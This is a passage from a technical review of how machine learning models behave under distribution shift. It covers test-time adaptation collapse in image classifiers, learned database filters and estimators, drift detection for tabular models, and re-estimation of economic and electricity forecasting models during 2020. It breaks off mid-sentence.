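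Recomputing the normalisation statistics, the first step of adaptation, raised accuracy on the medium level from 17.3% to 27.9%, but adding the second step, Tent's entropy updates, cut it to 1.4%. For some methods the problem had not shown up in short tests, since CoTTA and ETA both comfortably beat the frozen network on the older benchmark.

Simply running ETA and restoring the original parameters every 1,000 batches gave the best scores. At 64 pictures per batch, that is about 117 resets in a run. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA peaks after only about 200 batches and then declines more slowly than it rose. On a separate set of distortions, accuracy varied only from 46.0% to 46.7% with resets every 500 to 2,000 batches, but fell to 42.1% with resets every 125, since the network then spends more of its time relearning.

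A toy example in the same work shows how one method can first help and then hurt. Two clouds of points represent two classes, and the shift rotates them slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the line joining the clouds. With moderate noise, Tent found a good direction for separating the classes and stayed there. With stronger noise, it found a good direction but then moved on toward the noisy one, where larger values made its predictions more confident but were little help in telling the classes apart.

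EATA's success also depended on the network. With a vision transformer, a newer design, it scored 44.4% on the older benchmark against the frozen copy's 40.1%, but on medium CCC it scored 38.5% against 42.0%. Strengthening its penalty lowered accuracy further, to 16.5% when the penalty was doubled. Periodic resetting scored 50.2%, but with another transformer on the hardest level it scored 8.0%, below the frozen network's 9.3%.

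Press and colleagues tested a slightly modified EATA. The official code uses undistorted ImageNet pictures to decide which parameters to protect, but they used the first 2,000 pictures of the stream, because a deployed model would not have access to its training data.

### Accurate pictures in a natural order

A photograph with sensor noise is not strictly clean data, but adaptation can also fail on accurate, undistorted pictures because of the order in which they arrive. A car's camera records mostly other cars on a motorway and more pedestrians in town. Gong and colleagues show such long runs of one class in real recordings of driving and human activity.

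Without the haze in the earlier example, only the class frequencies have changed since training (label shift). A frozen network gives each car a value of +2 and labels it correctly. An adapting network that receives a batch of only cars subtracts their mean, which is 2, leaving 0 and erasing the feature that identified them. The entropy step then pushes the parameters in one direction, as in the table of offsets.

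Gong and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes with the same 15 kinds of distortion. Their method misclassified 17.6% of the pictures when they came in random order and 21.1% when pictures of the same class came in runs. The best earlier method misclassified about 36% with the pictures in runs. Part of their remedy is to undo the order by updating from a memory of 64 pictures kept balanced across the predicted classes.

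The losses can be much larger. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent for one of 12 test scenarios at a time and then ran it on the others. In the worst case, it scored 66 points below the frozen model. When they chose the settings with the best average accuracy across scenarios, existing methods did no better than the frozen model. An operator would be in a similar position, since nobody knows what conditions are coming. More than half of the earlier methods scored below the frozen model in the class-ordered tests of *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (2024).

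Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each picture, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect them. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, found networks with these layers more stable than those with batch normalisation when batches were small, distortions were mixed or class frequencies were uneven. But Tent could still make these networks collapse, and class order was not the only cause. With group normalisation and randomly ordered pictures, Tent worked well under medium noise, but under severe noise the network came to give nearly every picture the same label.

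The order in which data arrive can also help improve predictions. Boudiaf and colleagues propose LAME, which leaves the network frozen and adjusts only its outputs, so that pictures with similar features tend to get the same label. *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* reports that LAME did very well when classes came in long runs but fell below the baseline when the runs were less pronounced. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses recent predictions to correct the current one. This raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% when classes were most persistent, but lowered it from 77.1% to 76.8% when the order was random. In the same paper, Tent stayed level with the baseline on the persistent streams, so such streams don't always cause a collapse.

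Results on video are less favourable. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) compared methods on several orderings of the same data, and earlier methods scored well below the frozen model on average. BATCLIP had the highest accuracy on randomly mixed batches but did far worse than the paper's own method when the data was grouped by class.

### How errors accumulate

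A security camera records the same changes of light every day, so a model that adapts to them will go through each condition many times. Hoang, Vo and Do (*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, 2023) simulated this by running RoTTA, a method designed for changing conditions, through CIFAR-10-C 20 times. RoTTA made fewer errors than the frozen network for the first few passes, but then its error rate rose above the frozen network's and stayed above it.

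To explain the decline, they analyse a very simple classifier that sorts numbers into two groups. The true means of the groups are a distance D apart. The classifier assigns each number to the group that fits it better and then moves that group's estimated mean towards the numbers it has just assigned. Suppose a share ε of the numbers assigned to group 0 really belong to group 1. If these are typical members of group 1, the average of everything assigned to group 0 is

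(1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁

which lies (1 − ε)D from the mean of group 1. The estimate for group 0 settles at that distance. With D = 10 and a steady 10% of wrong assignments, it stops 9 units away, which is fairly harmless. At 30% it stops 7 units away.

Collapse happens only if the share of errors keeps rising. As the estimate for group 0 moves towards group 1, the classifier tends to assign more of group 1's members to group 0, which moves the estimate further. If the groups are equally large, this ends when the classifier assigns every number to group 0, at which point ε is 50% and the estimate is in the middle of all the data, 5 units from each true mean.

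In this analysis, a method that updates more slowly but makes the same errors settles on the same estimate, only later. Hoang and colleagues set the rising error rate by flipping correct labels, and they assume that the class frequencies never change. Their theorem explains how growing errors lead to collapse, while the finding that returning conditions make the errors grow comes from experiments.

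A common safeguard is to slow the changes down by averaging. One copy of the network, the teacher, labels the data, and a second copy, the student, learns from those labels. After each step, the teacher's parameters are replaced by a weighted average of its own, with weight β, and the student's, with weight 1 − β. But with the usual β of 0.999, the teacher's original parameters have a weight of 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The student's mistakes enter the teacher's parameters and make its labels worse.

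*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, by Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), found that this averaging only delayed collapse. On one pass through ImageNet-C, a student with an averaged teacher scored 27.3%, against 18.0% for the unadapted network. Over 20 passes it scored 7.9%. With a teacher that never changed, the student scored 31.3%. A teacher that updated even more slowly, with β = 0.9999, did better than the fixed one over 20 passes but much worse over 100.

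### New evidence from 2026

Other recent results are more favourable to adaptation. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested all 75 combinations of distortion and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using 10,000 pictures and a fresh copy of the network for each. Tent raised accuracy by 13.29 points on average (95% confidence interval 10.28 to 16.29). The gain was largest in the conditions where the frozen network was least accurate. Under severe impulse noise, for example, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 67.0%.

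Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone gained 12.17 points, so most of the benefit came from the step that also worked in the long CCC runs. Tent scored below the frozen network in six of the 75 conditions. The losses were small, such as 1.14 points on slightly brightened pictures, and occurred in mild conditions where the frozen network was already at least 90% accurate and adaptation had few errors to correct.

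Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested the methods on a continuous stream of 256 batches with six severe distortions, without resetting the network. No method collapsed. When Gaussian noise came back after 160 batches of other distortions, Tent scored 76.4%, up from 74.4% when the noise first appeared. They warn that the study covers one data set and one network, and that they did not test longer streams.

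Other papers from the same year still find collapse and propose more selective resets. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) argue that resetting on a fixed schedule happens too early or too late and discards useful learning along with the errors. Their method averages the predictions in each batch and resets when the average is more concentrated on a few classes than it has recently been. It restores the layers nearest the output first, because errors from wrong labels tend to start there, and restores more layers when the concentration is greater. They report a 44.12% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard level of CCC. This is presumably a relative gain, since ResNet-50 accuracies there are mostly around 10% or lower.

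Concentrated predictions can also be correct, as when a camera sees only cars for a while. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, avoid relying on the current stream by storing one picture for each predicted class. Their method regularly classifies the stored pictures again and resets the network if too many of them now get the same label. They tested it on pictures that arrive one at a time, so an adaptive method has very little data for each update. On foggy ImageNet pictures, Tent scored about 1.5%, and recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs, while the new method never collapsed.

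Most papers that find collapse also propose a cure, so their authors have some incentive to choose streams on which older methods fail. Guha Majumdar and Saha propose no method. But the two sets of results don't really contradict each other, because the test conditions were so different.

### Why the results differ

Length is the most obvious difference. A full CCC run has about 117,000 batches, compared with 256 in the stream that showed no collapse. That stream would have ended about a quarter of the way to the first periodic reset, roughly when ETA reaches its best accuracy. Measuring length in pictures can be misleading because the number of updates also matters, and Tent updates after every picture when they arrive one at a time.

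But length can't be the whole explanation, because Tent did not collapse when Press and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million pictures. The likely reason is that Tent starts with much better predictions there. With recomputed statistics alone, the network in the 75-condition study was about 80% accurate at the highest severity, against 28% for ResNet-50 on medium CCC. Tent therefore reinforced mostly correct predictions on CIFAR-10-C and mostly wrong ones on CCC. The contrast that Niu and colleagues found between medium and severe noise also fits this explanation, though none of these studies tests it directly.

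Class order can remove that protection. RoTTA collapsed on CIFAR-10-C when the classes came in clumps and the conditions kept returning, whereas Tent had processed 100 million pictures from that data set without collapsing. Because the methods differ, this comparison does not isolate the effect of order. Hwang and colleagues changed the order while keeping the method the same. With single ImageNet pictures, grouping by class cut EATA's average accuracy from 38.2% to 30.8% but left Tent's almost unchanged, at 24.1% and 24.9%.

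The network's design also matters. On CCC, EATA stayed above the frozen copy with ResNet-50 but fell below it with a vision transformer. This happened even though such transformers use layer normalisation, which generally makes adaptation more stable. A favourable result with one network is therefore weak evidence about another. No study here varies length, order, starting accuracy and design together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

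### What artificial distortions can show

With artificial distortions, researchers can isolate the effect of updating. They know the correct label of every picture, can hold the difficulty steady, and can show the same streams to the frozen and adapting copies. The CCC results are therefore strong evidence that the updates caused the collapse.

These experiments provide much less evidence about how often this would happen in use, because their designers choose how severe the distortions are, how quickly they change and in what order they come. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) notes that research on test-time adaptation relies mainly on such distortions. It gives the orange haze from a wildfire as a real example of the same general kind of change, but a camera in a real fire would also record different things in a different order.

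The usual averages also mix accurate pictures of changed conditions, represented by fog and brightness, with recording errors such as sensor noise. In the 75-condition study, Tent gained 28 points on noise but only 5 on weather distortions, a group that includes fog and brightness. The frozen network was already fairly accurate on weather, so there was less to gain. Even so, a large average improvement on CIFAR-10-C comes disproportionately from better accuracy on bad recordings, and adapting hurt in several conditions with mild changes in fog or brightness.

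Most benchmarks also give the adapting copy as much time as it needs to update. Sreeram and colleagues consider a stream in which data keeps arriving during updates. If the system misses half of the batches while updating, it needs more than twice the frozen network's accuracy on the other half to do better overall. The method that most often had the highest accuracy without a time limit did not come first in 211 of their 240 timed tests on ImageNet-C.

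The biggest limitation of these benchmarks is that distorting a picture, such as adding fog to a photo of a cat, does not change its correct label. So they test covariate shift and, when the classes arrive in runs, label shift, but not concept drift. If empty streets become dangerous but look the same, a method that learns only from inputs has nothing to adapt to without the true outcomes.

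## Experiments with models retrained on changing data

Giving a model the correct answers should stop it from training on its own mistakes. Databases are a good place to test this because correct answers are usually easy to obtain and each learned component replaces a conventional one that can serve as a baseline. Unlike in the image experiments, the correct answers can also change.

### Filters for set membership

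A membership filter is a small summary of a large set, used to check whether an item belongs to the set. A browser, for example, could use one to check web addresses against a list of malicious sites that is too long to keep in memory. If the filter returns "no", the address is definitely not on the list. If it returns "yes", the browser has to check the full list, because some absent addresses also get a "yes". The false positive rate is the share of absent items that get a "yes", and each of these causes an unnecessary lookup.

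A conventional filter stores short codes computed from the items, and a false positive occurs when an absent item has the same code as a stored one. A *learned filter* adds a model that scores each item by its features, such as the length of the address. A high score produces an immediate "yes", and a conventional backup filter decides the remaining cases. If the model wrongly accepts a share f_m of absent items and the backup wrongly accepts a share f_b of the rest, the overall false positive rate is

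f_m + (1 − f_m)f_b

With both shares at 1%, the overall rate is about 2%. If a change in the set raises the model's share to 10%, the overall rate rises to 10.9%. Even a perfect backup could not bring it below 10%.

An *adaptive filter*, which has no model, lengthens a stored code whenever a lookup reveals that the code caused a false positive, so the same item doesn't cause the same mistake again. A *stacked filter* instead stores extra information about absent items that people often look up.

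Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026), in *How to Train Your Filter*, compared these designs on sets whose contents change. They used 162,798 web addresses, 800,000 computer programs and about 8.5 million records of network traffic. At first the filters held the malicious addresses, the malicious programs and the traffic that used a particular protocol. Over 10 million random queries, they repeatedly replaced a fifth of each filter's contents with items that had been absent. Five replacements changed the whole set, and five more restored it. After each replacement, they rebuilt the filters with the correct contents and retrained the learned filters' models.

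After retraining, the learned filters' false positive rates fell sharply on the network records but generally rose on the web addresses and programs. The adaptive filter's rate jumped after each replacement, then dropped quickly as it corrected its mistakes. The stacked filter, rebuilt each time with a new sample of queries, had consistently low rates that the adaptive filter didn't beat.

The web addresses show why correct labels may not be enough. After five replacements, the filter held 55,681 harmless addresses, and another 51,436 were not in it. Length and character counts can help separate malicious addresses from harmless ones, but probably not the harmless addresses in the filter from those outside it. Retraining gave the model correct, current labels, but its features were no longer closely related to them.

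When the set did not change and the queries resembled the training data, learned filters had false positive rates up to about 100 times lower than the other designs. They were less reliable when a few items made up most of the queries. On one list of blocked sites, their false positive rate was nearly 50% in the worst run, because the model repeats a mistake every time the same item is queried.

This experiment compares designs, so it does not isolate the effect of retraining. A learned filter that kept its original model and rebuilt only its backup might well have done worse, because that model would have kept accepting malicious addresses after they had left the set. The change is also extreme, since a real list of malicious sites doesn't turn into a list of harmless ones. The experiment does show that a conventional design can perform better than a retrained model after a change this large.

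Retraining was also slow. Even the faster of the two learned filters took at least 100 times as long to build as the adaptive and stacked filters. The learned filters ran in Python and the others in faster languages, but most of the learned filters' build time went into training the model.

### Estimating the size of a query

Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many rows each step will produce. If the estimate is ten rows, the database can look them up one by one, but if it is a million, reading the whole table is faster. A bad estimate can therefore lead to a slow plan. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, estimates row counts from stored statistics, while a learned estimator is a model trained on the data or on earlier queries.

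The conventional method also adapts. *PLANSIEVE* (2025) explains that PostgreSQL's ANALYZE command collects new statistics when the data change, whereas learned estimators need periodic retraining.

A learned estimator can still do better than PostgreSQL's own when data drifts. *In-Context Adaptation to Concept Drift for Learned Database Operations* (2025) replaced PostgreSQL's estimator with FLAIR, which is designed to adapt to drift. Queries ran up to 1.9 times as fast, nearly as fast as they did with the true row counts, and the advantage was larger under severe drift.

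*NeurBench* (2025) found that learned query optimisers, which help choose the query plan, generally became less accurate and slower when the data changed. One of them, Bao, gives hints to the conventional optimiser, so it still relies partly on the database's own estimates. But a general decline does not show that any of these methods did worse than the conventional optimiser.

Even when retraining improves row-count estimates, it can take more time than it saves. In *SWatcher+*, Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated sales records in PostgreSQL. The database held 60 days of sales, and they moved this window forward one day at a time until they had replaced every sale. A simple monitoring scheme kept true row counts for a sample of past query conditions and retrained the estimator when its errors on that sample grew too large.

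In one setting, with 1,500 monitored conditions, the scheme reduced the queries' running time by 66 seconds compared with never retraining. But the scheme itself took 116 seconds, so never retraining was 50 seconds faster overall. Retraining took about 38 of the 116 seconds, which was less than it saved, but monitoring took about 73 more to keep the true counts up to date. The operator couldn't drop the monitoring because it determined when to retrain and supplied the training data.

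Liu and colleagues' improved method monitors only the conditions where a better estimate would lead to a noticeably faster plan, which typically reduces the number monitored by about 90%. It also uses the true counts to correct estimates without waiting for the next retraining. With one estimator, its total running time was between 44% and 101% of the time with periodic retraining. It was faster for 14 of 16 types of query, even though the researchers had chosen the best retraining interval in hindsight. These figures do not compare the method with PostgreSQL's own estimator.

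Liu and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that replacing some estimates with true counts can produce a worse query plan. This can happen when two errors cancel out and only one is corrected. Suppose an estimator expects 100 matching orders with ten deliveries each, when there are really 1,000 orders with one delivery each. Its estimate of 1,000 deliveries is correct. If the database corrects the number of orders to 1,000 but still assumes ten deliveries each, the estimate becomes 10,000 deliveries, ten times too high.

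The count in this example is accurate, but using it makes the final estimate worse. To remedy this, Liu and colleagues store a compensating factor from earlier runs, which here would be 0.1, and apply it together with the corrected count.

### A model prepared for drift in advance

Instead of being retrained after a change, a model can be trained on simulated changes beforehand. TabPFN is a model for data in tables that learns from millions of synthetic data sets. For a new task, it uses labelled examples to predict the labels of new rows, without changing its parameters. In its synthetic training tasks, the labelled examples and the new rows come from the same distribution, so there is no distribution shift. Drift-Resilient TabPFN instead trains on simulated systems whose causal relations change over time.

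*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests this version on 14 data sets, each split into a familiar part and a shifted part. In Covertype, the familiar records describe forest at 2,000 to 2,500 metres and the shifted records describe forest above 3,000 metres. In PACS, the familiar pictures are photographs and the shifted ones are paintings, cartoons and sketches. Another network first turns the pictures into columns of numbers. The researchers count a shift as harmful if ordinary TabPFN's accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, a drop unlikely to happen by chance. Seven of the 14 shifts were harmful.

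The drift-resilient version did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Its accuracy on shifted data was 1.4 points lower on average across all 14 data sets and 2.2 points lower on the seven with harmful shifts, which implies an average loss of about 0.6 points on the other seven. All seven harmful shifts remained harmful under the drift-resilient version. It was measurably worse on PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

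This is a demanding test, because replacing photographs with sketches is quite different from the gradual changes in the simulations. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the approach handles the kind of drift it was built for. But an operator would not know in advance which kind of change to expect. The losses were also small compared with the drops in accuracy caused by the harmful shifts themselves, which ranged from 7 to 84 points.

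### Detecting a shift before adapting to it

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector should come before any adaptation. They argue that deciding how to change a model is different from deciding whether to trust its predictions, and that adaptation is a risky substitute for detection when the adaptive method was not designed for that kind of shift. They add that a detector could reveal when the adaptation is causing the problem.

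Their own detector, CALD, checks 128 unlabelled rows at a time. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to predict correctly on labelled examples from familiar data while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new rows. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these two aims conflict and the loss on the labelled examples stays high. If the new rows are unfamiliar, the model can reverse its predictions on them with less effect on the labelled examples, so the loss is lower. An unusually low loss triggers an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of batches without any shift would trigger one.

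They tried CALD with TabPFN and with a similar model, TabICL. The table gives the share of shifted batches that triggered an alarm.

| Data set | Change in accuracy (points) | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes (hospital readmission) | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon (reviews) | −1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit (default) | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
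| Folktables (income) | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank (telemarketing) | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | −4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | −7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds (birds) | −11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | −12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| UCI Heart (heart disease) | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| PACS (pictures) | −27.9 | 100% | 100% |
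| Covertype (forest) | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

With TabICL, CALD gave an alarm for 95% of batches from harmful shifts, averaged over the seven data sets, but also for 43% of batches from harmless shifts. With TabPFN, the figures were 77% and 53%. The researchers chose CALD's settings partly by using known shifted data, although fixed settings gave similar average results.

Nguyen and colleagues report that CALD has the best balance among the 16 methods they compared. But a much simpler score, based on how confident the model is in its predictions, also raised an alarm for 95% of harmful batches and 55% of harmless ones. CALD's advantage over this score depends on a single data set, Adult. Without it, the false alarm rate is 50% for CALD with TabICL and 48% for the simpler score.

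Some false alarms are unavoidable because a change in the inputs is not the same thing as a loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues express the fall in accuracy as

E[(r − 1)ℓ]

Here the average is over familiar data, r is how many times as common a case has become, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets that case wrong and 0 otherwise, so only the cases the model gets wrong affect the result. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and a shift makes those cases twice as common, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If a shift only changes the mix of cases the model gets right, accuracy stays at 90%, however different the inputs look. CALD can respond to both kinds of shift. On the Diabetes data, for example, at least 92% of batches triggered an alarm even though accuracy rose.

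The results support using a detector to decide when to distrust a model, but not when to adapt it. CALD with TabICL gave an alarm for at least 99% of shifted batches on PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, the three data sets on which the drift-resilient version was measurably worse. An operator who switched to that version after each alarm would have lowered accuracy further. An alarm is a good reason to hold back predictions or collect new labels, but choosing a remedy also requires evidence that it works on the new data.

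### Re-weighting old data or correcting the old model

An operator who has new inputs but no new outcomes can *re-weight* the old labelled data, giving more influence to old examples that resemble the new inputs. If patients over 70 make up 10% of a clinic's old records but 30% of its new patients, each old record of a patient over 70 gets a weight of 3 and every other old record gets a weight of about 0.78. Under covariate shift, this makes the old records representative of the new patients if the weights account for all the relevant differences.

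Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, tested re-weighting on 292 artificial shifts in data about income, credit and health. For each shift, they split a data set by one feature, such as age above or below the median. They trained the original model on one part plus a tenth of the other, and tested it on the rest.

Models trained from scratch on data re-weighted with the paper's own method performed 51% to 65% worse than the original model in relative terms, depending on how severe the shift was. Models trained with three other weighting methods also did much worse. The weights caused the drop, since new models trained on the same data with equal weights performed within 2% of the original.

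A likely reason is that re-weighting left the model with too few useful examples. After a split at the median, only about 9% of the training examples came from the part the researchers tested on. Weighting the training data to resemble this part therefore puts most of the emphasis on those few examples.

Correcting the original model worked much better. The researchers kept that model and added a series of small models, each trained to reduce the remaining errors on the re-weighted data. This improved performance by 11% to 24% on average, depending on the severity of the shift, and the corrected model did better than the original in 97.9% of the shifts.

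However, the weights contributed little to this success. The same kind of correction with equal weights improved performance by 9% to 24% and beat the original in 96.9% of the shifts. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from further training on additional old data rather than from adapting to the new population.

Poor weights could still do harm. In tests on US census data from different states and years, the corrected model beat the original in 98.4% of cases with equal weights and 98.1% with the researchers' own weights, but in only 78.0% with weights from an earlier method, SEES-C.

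Re-weighting was much more useful when the model was too simple for the data. A straight line can't fit every part of a curved relation, so it helps to fit the part where the new inputs lie. With linear models on the artificial shifts, the researchers' weights improved performance by 25% to 57%, while the results with equal weights ranged from a 0.5% loss to a 4.4% gain.

Amoukou and colleagues also prove that a corrected model is at least as accurate as the original on the new data if its improvement on the re-weighted data is greater than

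2(d + λ)

Here d measures how much the re-weighted and new inputs differ in ways that matter to the models being considered, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one of them can achieve on the two data sets. If d is 2 percentage points and λ is 3, the improvement has to exceed 10 points.

The operator cannot calculate λ without the new outcomes. λ may be large under concept drift, because no single model fits both the old and new relations. A large improvement on the re-weighted data can then be misleading. In the wildfire example, giving more weight to past mornings with empty streets would only have strengthened the link between an empty street and a good route.

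## Replays of economic, electricity and health records

In a replay, researchers feed real records to a model in their original order and compare each forecast with what happened next. The changes in these records actually occurred, whereas researchers chose the changes in the experiments described so far. As in the image experiments, they can run a frozen copy of the model alongside the updating one.

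### Testing models on the past

A fair replay gives the model only the data available on each date. This takes care, because many figures are published late and statistical agencies keep revising them. *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2020) lists what a forecaster of the US economy had on 30 April 2020. Interest rates and share prices were available for April, but unemployment figures ran only to March, and GDP for January to March was only a first estimate. The paper's data came from an archive that preserves each series as it stood on a given date.

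Many medical studies shuffle all their records and set some aside for testing, so a model may learn from patients treated in 2015 and then make predictions for patients treated in 2012. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) checked the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning and health and found that none took time into account. When they tested models on their own data, shuffling mostly gave higher accuracy than any model available at the time could have achieved.

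A replay is more realistic than an imposed shift, partly because inputs, outcomes and the relation between them can all change together, as they do in a pandemic.

The main weakness of these replays is that history contains few large breaks. Schorfheide and Song made forecasts in 17 months, but all during the same pandemic. If each break favoured one of two equally good methods at random, a given method would still win five breaks in a row about 3% of the time. Ruling out luck to that degree therefore takes five separate breaks with the same winner, and testing more data from 2020 doesn't add another break.

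### A model of the US economy in 2020

A *vector autoregression*, or VAR, forecasts several series together from their own recent values. With only unemployment U and output G, and a memory of one month, it would be

U(t) = a₁ + b₁U(t−1) + c₁G(t−1) + shock

G(t) = a₂ + b₂U(t−1) + c₂G(t−1) + shock

The coefficients come from fitting the equations to past data. The shocks are what the equations don't predict, and their usual size determines how wide the forecast's margin of error should be. Schorfheide and Song's model covers eleven US series, including GDP, unemployment, consumer prices and share prices. Its equations use values from the previous six months, which gives 737 coefficients to estimate from data starting in 1964.

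They compared a version that kept the coefficients estimated from data up to the end of 2019 with one that re-estimated them as the pandemic data came in. The frozen version still used the new data as the starting point for each forecast. Only its coefficients, which describe how one month leads to the next, stayed the same.

In July 2020 they concluded that forecasts with the old coefficients "appear to be more stable and reasonable". They were judging plausibility, since most of the outcomes were still months away. At the end of June, the central forecasts with the old and re-estimated coefficients were quite similar. The main difference was that re-estimation made the margins of error much wider.

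A single extreme month can do that. Suppose the shocks in the 672 months from 1964 to 2019 have a standard deviation of 1, and the next month brings a shock of 20. The standard deviation of all 673 shocks is then about 1.26. The margin on every later forecast becomes about a quarter wider, even if the following months are ordinary.

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in a longer version of the paper, compared the forecasts with what had happened since. Re-estimation did the most harm in May 2020, just after the figures for April arrived. The central forecast for the end of 2020 put GDP more than 40% below its December 2019 level with the new coefficients, and about 20% below with the old ones. GDP returned to its earlier level during 2021, so both forecasts were much too low, but the re-estimated one was roughly twice as far off.

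They trace the wider margins to the larger estimated shocks, but do not explain why the central forecast fell so far. A simplified example with one series suggests a reason. Suppose each month's deviation from normal is about 0.9 times the previous month's. This estimate comes from 100 months in which the squared deviations add up to 100. Then March is 1.5 below normal and April is 20 below. Least squares multiplies each month's deviation by the previous month's, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared previous deviations. The new estimate is

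(90 + 1.5 × 20)/(100 + 1.5²) = 1.17

The coefficient was fitted as if April's collapse were the usual result of a small fall in March. Because it is above 1, each month's predicted shortfall is larger than the last, and the forecast is 23.5 below normal for May and 72 below for December. With the old coefficient, the forecasts are 18 and 8.6 below normal. If May is in fact 18 below normal, the estimated coefficient drops back to 0.96, and most of the damage to the forecasts ends after a month.

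The real forecasts followed the same sequence. The two versions differed little in April, before the extreme data arrived, then a lot in May and less in June. By January 2021 their central forecasts were very similar again. The real model's coefficients probably moved much less than in this example, because it had far more data and its estimation method favours forecasts in which each series stays where it is. The evidence that re-estimation made the central forecast worse comes mostly from one month.

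### Comparison with professional forecasters

The frozen version beat the re-estimated one but could still have been a poor forecaster, so Schorfheide and Song also compared it with the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters.

At the end of April 2020, the model with the old coefficients predicted that GDP would shrink by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%. GDP actually shrank by 9.4%, and unemployment averaged 13.1%. The median professional forecast for GDP was much closer.

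Re-estimating the coefficients would not have helped in April, because the latest monthly figures on jobs and production were for March, when the downturn had barely begun. The professional forecasters had another week or two to respond. They could also adjust their forecasts for closures reported in the news, which none of the model's eleven series recorded directly.

In May and June the model had the opposite problem. It predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its earlier level until the end of 2021 and that unemployment would remain above 13%, but unemployment fell below 6%. The professionals expected a much faster recovery and were much more accurate. Shocks fade slowly in the model because past recessions faded slowly. If 99% of a deviation carries over from each month to the next, 83% of it is left after 18 months, compared with about 2% if 80% carries over.

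From July 2020 the model did about as well as the professionals, and sometimes better. The professionals surveyed in July forecast GDP 3% to 5% lower than the model did, and the model was more accurate. But the model's July forecast for unemployment was too high, and the actual rate fell outside its 90% margin. Both the model and the professionals missed the rise in inflation in 2021.

Schorfheide and Song base these comparisons on charts, not average errors, because they had only six quarterly surveys. They reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2024. In the second quarter of 2020, the frozen model did better than its updated copy but worse than a survey of experts.

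### Excluding the shock or modelling it

Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving March to June 2020 out of the estimation and using all the data after that. This worked well, but the months are easier to choose in hindsight, because nobody knew in May 2020 that the most extreme ones would end in June. They acknowledge that exclusion makes sense only if the pandemic left the basic workings of the economy unchanged. If it had permanently altered how output and unemployment move together, the excluded months would have been among the most useful.

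Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, accept that dropping these months may be fine for estimating the coefficients but object to it for forecasting. A model estimated only on calm months gives almost no probability to another month as volatile as these, so its margins of error are too narrow.

Their alternative keeps the extreme months but multiplies the size of the model's shocks by a factor s. Before March 2020, s is 1. Each of the first three months of the pandemic gets its own value, and after that the excess over 1 shrinks at a constant rate:

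s = 1 + (s₃ − 1)ρᵏ

Here s₃ is the value for the third month, k is the number of months since then, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The method estimates the three values and ρ from the data.

The estimation weights each month by 1/s², so a month with s = 10 counts a hundredth as much as an ordinary one, which is almost the same as dropping it. But the forecasts also use s to scale up the expected size of the next shocks, so the margins of error start wide and then narrow as s falls. How fast they narrow depends heavily on ρ. If s₃ is 10, s falls to 1.6 after a year with a ρ of 0.8, but only to 5.9 with a ρ of 0.95.

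When Schorfheide and Song tried this method in their own model, ρ was high and the margins stayed wide. They call the margins for GDP unreasonably wide in hindsight. The central forecasts were similar to those from dropping the data, and the forecast for GDP in January 2021 was slightly more accurate.

Lenza and Primiceri have softened their objection to dropping the data. In the 2020 abstract of *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, they wrote that it "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the journal version (2022) they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty". One pandemic is not enough to establish how wide the margins should have been. A correct 90% margin misses one time in ten, and the forecasts made during 2020 overlap so much that a single surprise could make many of them wrong together.

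Both sides of the dispute give the extreme months little influence on the coefficients, but they disagree about how much those months should widen the forecasts. Ordinary re-estimation gives those months full weight when estimating both the coefficients and the width of the forecasts.

### French electricity demand in the lockdown

Adaptation improved electricity forecasts in the same spring. The usual models predict demand from the calendar and the weather, using relations learned from past years, and they performed poorly once people had to stay at home. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) proposes adaptive methods that had significantly smaller errors during the lockdown.

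They start from a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves, such as one for temperature and one for the time of year. One of their methods updates this model with a Kalman filter. In its simplest form, the filter corrects an estimate after each observation by

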